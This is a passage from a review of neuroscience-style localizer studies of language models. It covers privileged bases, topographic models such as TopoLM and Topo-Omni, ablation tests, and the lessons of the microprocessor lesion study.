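Trained models favour some coordinates over others. If every rotation were equally likely, single units would have no special meaning and localizers would be selecting arbitrary mixtures. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary in practice, although the mathematics of the transformer suggests they should be. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its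 step size separately for each weight. They also tested LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as possible causes and ruled both out.

Later experiments support this explanation. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, reports that a 12-million-parameter language model had no favoured coordinates when trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating a small matrix problem changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change gradient descent's solution. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. That rotation mixed parameters from across the model, which is a much more drastic change than rotating the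 residual stream.

The units that localizers select are therefore not arbitrary mixtures, but part of their selectivity may come from the training algorithm. A model trained with another algorithm might process language just as well with few selective units.

Researchers can avoid the problem by looking for a direction instead of a unit. They subtract the average vector for non-words from the average vector for sentences, then remove the part of each activation that lies along this difference. Rotating the activations rotates the direction too, so the lesion has the same effect after any rotation. In the two-dimensional example, it removes the whole signal from both versions. However, outlier dimensions can distort a raw difference more than they distort a t-statistic.

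### MLP neurons

MLP neurons don't have this ambiguity, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each one separately. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, it turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation therefore changes the model's behaviour.

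Rotating the residual stream does not change the values of MLP neurons either. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning* shows that the adjusted weights undo the rotation before the non-linear step and reapply it afterwards.

The coordinate objection applies fully to AlKhamissi and colleagues and to the other studies that selected block outputs, but not to Han and colleagues, who selected MLP neurons. MLP neurons are also closer to biological neurons in that they respond non-linearly to their combined input.

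### What counts as an individual

Both sides in the 2006 dispute over localizers assumed that different people have the same functional areas, though in slightly different places. This assumption lets brain researchers treat participants as a sample and draw conclusions about people in general.

Researchers usually treat each language model as one participant, but the comparison is loose. Many models share an architecture and much of their training text. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B are less independent than two people drawn at random, and a model before and after instruction training is more like one person tested at two ages. A significant result in ten such models is therefore weaker evidence about language models in general than it would be if the models were independent. A model also gives the same activations whenever it receives the same text, so the noise in a localizer comes from the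 choice of texts, not from the participant.

The closest equivalent to a group of people would be copies of one model that start from different random weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine such copies of Pythia-70m. A tool trained to reconstruct one copy's activations failed on the others, but after a single rotation to align the copies, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The copies represent similar information but have no common coordinates, so a unit's number in one copy does not indicate its role in another. The paper describes the rotations as essentially random. Much of its evidence would look the same if the copies differed only in the order and signs of their coordinates, so it does not conflict with the finding that each model favours some coordinates.

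Researchers can compare models without matching units across them by looking at how tasks relate to one another within each model. Han's team measured how much the neurons for different tasks overlapped in each of their six models. The ranking of overlaps was similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.70, which shows that the models divide up the tasks in a similar way.

Some models share coordinates with the brain because researchers train them to predict its activity. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) used six people's brain recordings to train a model that predicts fMRI responses to speech at points on the surface of the brain. They describe the model as an "in-silico subject" and ran a language localizer on its predictions, comparing 32 pieces of clear speech with degraded versions. The areas the localizer finds can be compared directly with a person's, but the resemblance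 comes from training on brain recordings, so it is not evidence that ordinary language models develop such areas.

### Training a model to have a spatial layout

Language areas in the brain are patches of neighbouring tissue, but the units of an ordinary model have no spatial arrangement and could be reordered without changing what the model computes. A few research groups have therefore trained models with a spatial layout. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts each unit's connections to nearby units, while *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the training objective.

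TopoLM is a small model of the GPT-2 type with 12 blocks. The team placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP part on a 28-by-28 grid. During training, the model minimised its usual prediction error plus a spatial loss for each grid:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and d)

Here r contains the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and d contains the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is lowest when nearby units respond alike and distant ones do not. The team calculated it on small neighbourhoods to save time. They also shuffled the positions separately for each grid, because otherwise the model reduced the loss by passing one spatial pattern through all its layers.

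Rathi and colleagues ran the language localizer with 160 sentences and 160 non-word lists and found several clusters of language-selective units. Most of the clusters responded alike to other kinds of text, as the brain's language areas do. Unlike the brain's language areas, however, the clusters did not respond more to sentences than to unconnected words. An otherwise identical model without the spatial loss did not match the brain's pattern well either.

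TopoLM was trained with a spatial loss that rewards clusters, so the clusters themselves are less informative than their match to a brain result the model was not trained to reproduce. An earlier fMRI study found separate responses to nouns and verbs for concrete words but not for abstract ones. Clustering in the model was measured with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring units are unrelated and near 1 when they are alike. In TopoLM, Moran's I for noun or verb preference was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. Without the spatial loss, the values were 0.11 and 0.12.

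The TopoLM paper also shows how much a scanner's blurring can make units look like a region. To imitate voxels, the team averaged each unit with its neighbours before testing its preference. With another set of nouns and verbs, this raised Moran's I from 0.48 to 0.81 in TopoLM, closer to the 0.96 they measured in brain data, and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the model without the spatial loss. After blurring, a model with almost no spatial organisation could therefore show more than half of the clustering seen in the brain.

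TopoLM scored 71% on BLiMP, compared with 76% for the model without the spatial loss, but did slightly better on GLUE. Each layer has its own map, so TopoLM has no continuous tissue that a lesion could spread through. The paper's main experiments did not ablate the clusters, so the evidence that they resemble language areas comes only from their location and responses.

### One sheet for sight, sound and language

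AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, joined a model's layers into a single sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts video, sound and text, and trained it further on 4,364 videos with a similar spatial loss to produce Topo-Omni. They chose to place the vision and audio parts side by side and the language part above them, so this arrangement is not a finding.

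For the localizers of higher abilities, the team gave text directly to the language part. The table shows the selectivity of the clusters they found, measured as d′, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. The last column converts d′ into the probability that a random target response exceeds a random control response, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Localizer | Target | Control | d′ | Probability |
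|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | sentences | non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | maths questions | questions about false beliefs and photographs | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | false-belief questions | false-photograph questions | 0.15 | 54% |

The language cluster is clearly selective, but the theory of mind cluster's responses to its two conditions overlap almost completely. The paper still reports a t-value of 25.4 for the theory of mind cluster, because the test treated its 598 units as separate observations. The spatial loss had trained neighbouring units to respond alike, so the units are far from independent. The multiple demand result is also hard to interpret, because its contrast compares maths with stories and the cluster could be responding to numbers instead of difficulty.

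The coordinate problem also applies to the sheet. After each layer, a trained matrix converts the activations into positions on the sheet, and a second matrix converts them back. The two matrices nearly cancel, so they could reorganise the map without changing what the model computes. Some or all of the clustering may therefore come from choosing coordinates that put similar responses side by side. If so, the clusters show only that such an arrangement is possible, which doesn't mean the original model already had separate regions.

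The Topo-Omni team ran causal tests on the visual clusters. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part, the model lost almost all ability to identify faces but could still identify most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units for the other categories left face identification nearly intact. When they pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their typical response to faces, the model reported a face in nearly every stimulus. The same treatment had much weaker effects for bodies, scenes and objects.

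This is good evidence that the face cluster is specialised, although the suppression was stronger than an ordinary lesion. The team pushed the units away from their typical response to faces, which can introduce a misleading signal as well as remove information. In the paper's main experiments, the team did not apply the same test to the language, multiple demand or theory of mind clusters, so there is less evidence that these clusters resemble brain networks than there is for the face cluster.

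### Building specialised modules in

Researchers can also train a model to have separate modules. The 2026 paper *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and others, uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only some of the model's parts. According to Han and colleagues, giving these experts brain-like specialisations preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer.

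Training separate modules for particular abilities is useful for engineering, but it answers a different question from the localizer studies. Switching off a module trained for social reasoning would test whether the training had worked. It could not show that models develop such a division on their own, or that the brain's division arose for the same reason. Such a model could help to check localizers, however, because researchers would know what each module was meant to do. They could see whether a theory of mind localizer selects units from the social module and an arithmetic localizer does not.

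### Separating language from thought in a text model

A person with severe aphasia can still look at pictures and point to an answer, but a text model that has lost language will fail most tests whether or not it can still reason.

Tests with equations or code reduce this problem. The narrower lesions in Han's study avoided it, but only because they left comprehension largely intact.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest using models that also accept images or sound. Topo-Omni would be suitable, although its team tested the higher abilities with text. Researchers could find its language units with sentences and non-words, ablate them, and then show the model the grid of flashing squares that neuroscientists use to locate the multiple demand network. The model would also need a way to answer that doesn't depend on language. For example, researchers could train a small classifier on the intact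 model's activations to read out the remembered squares, then apply it after the ablation.

The reverse test, ablating the multiple demand units, is just as important. If it harmed memory for the squares but not grammar, and ablating the language units did the opposite, neither result could be due to one task being easier to disrupt. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

### Convergence without an energy cost

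Han and colleagues give the best argument for taking the analogy seriously. If brains and language models both separate language from several kinds of reasoning, the separation may be a good solution to a problem they share. Biologists similarly learn which traits are useful by looking for ones that evolved more than once, such as echolocation in bats and whales.

Language models can also help to rule out saving energy as an explanation for this separation in the brain. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and using a small, dedicated set of neurons for each task could reduce that. Training does not penalise a language model for having many active neurons, so if it still develops specialised groups, saving energy cannot be necessary for specialisation.

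Han and colleagues propose that specialisation prevents interference between abilities. A model reading the end of a detective novel may need to parse a sentence, infer a motive and work out whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons handled all three tasks, their signals could become mixed. Training on one ability could also damage another by changing neurons that both use. The team cites earlier networks that divided in a similar way, including a vision network that developed separate parts for recognising faces and recognising objects.

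This explanation is plausible but untested in language models. One test would be to train some models on text that mixes the different kinds of reasoning and others on text that keeps them apart, then compare how specialised their neurons become.

Language models and brains are also less independent than the examples from biology. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, but language models learn from text that people wrote. People write about mathematics, feelings and falling objects in different words and different kinds of document, which may encourage a model to use different neurons for them. Han's controls for wording and meaning only partly remove this concern. The match with the brain is also partly an assumption, since Han's team acknowledges that many of its 46 tasks have never been run in a brain scanner.

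Even genuine convergence would not mean that brains and models work alike. Bat and bird wings, another of Han's examples, serve the same purpose but have different structures. Brains and models could likewise divide up the same abilities but carry them out differently.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much lesions can reveal about a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

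| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped one or two games | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they contribute to a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that only that game happened to need in order to start. No transistor is specialised for a game, though a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

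Measuring responses was also misleading. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they were not directly involved in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in parts of the chip, the averages had rhythms much like those in brain signals but revealed little about how the chip processed information. A part can therefore respond distinctively, and disabling it can cause a selective deficit, even if it does not perform the function that either result suggests.

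If losing the language localizer's units harms more than language, they may resemble the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game. Units that affect only arithmetic or false-belief questions could be like the Donkey Kong transistors, necessary for one benchmark because it requires some simple operation. The theory of mind units that also mattered for tracking the contents of boxes are a likely example.

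The comparison with the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied has limits. They note that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. Localizer studies also remove hundreds of units together, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing a larger piece, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate its function from others. They still wouldn't count this as understanding, because knowing where a function is located does not explain how it works.

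Jonas and Kording suggest testing one operation at a time. If the chip had repeated a single calculation instead of running a whole game, lesions could have revealed more about each transistor's role. Han's minimal pairs come closer to this than a benchmark such as MATH. Han's team also ablated one task's neurons during other tasks. This is a useful check because Jonas and Kording expected that a transistor necessary for one game would probably not be as important in new games.

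Passing the check shows that related tasks depend on some of the same neurons, but it doesn't show what those neurons do. Neurons shared by addition and subtraction might do the calculation, recognise digits or prepare a number as the answer. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by changing the neurons' inputs and predicting their outputs, as an engineer can for the adding circuit in the chip.
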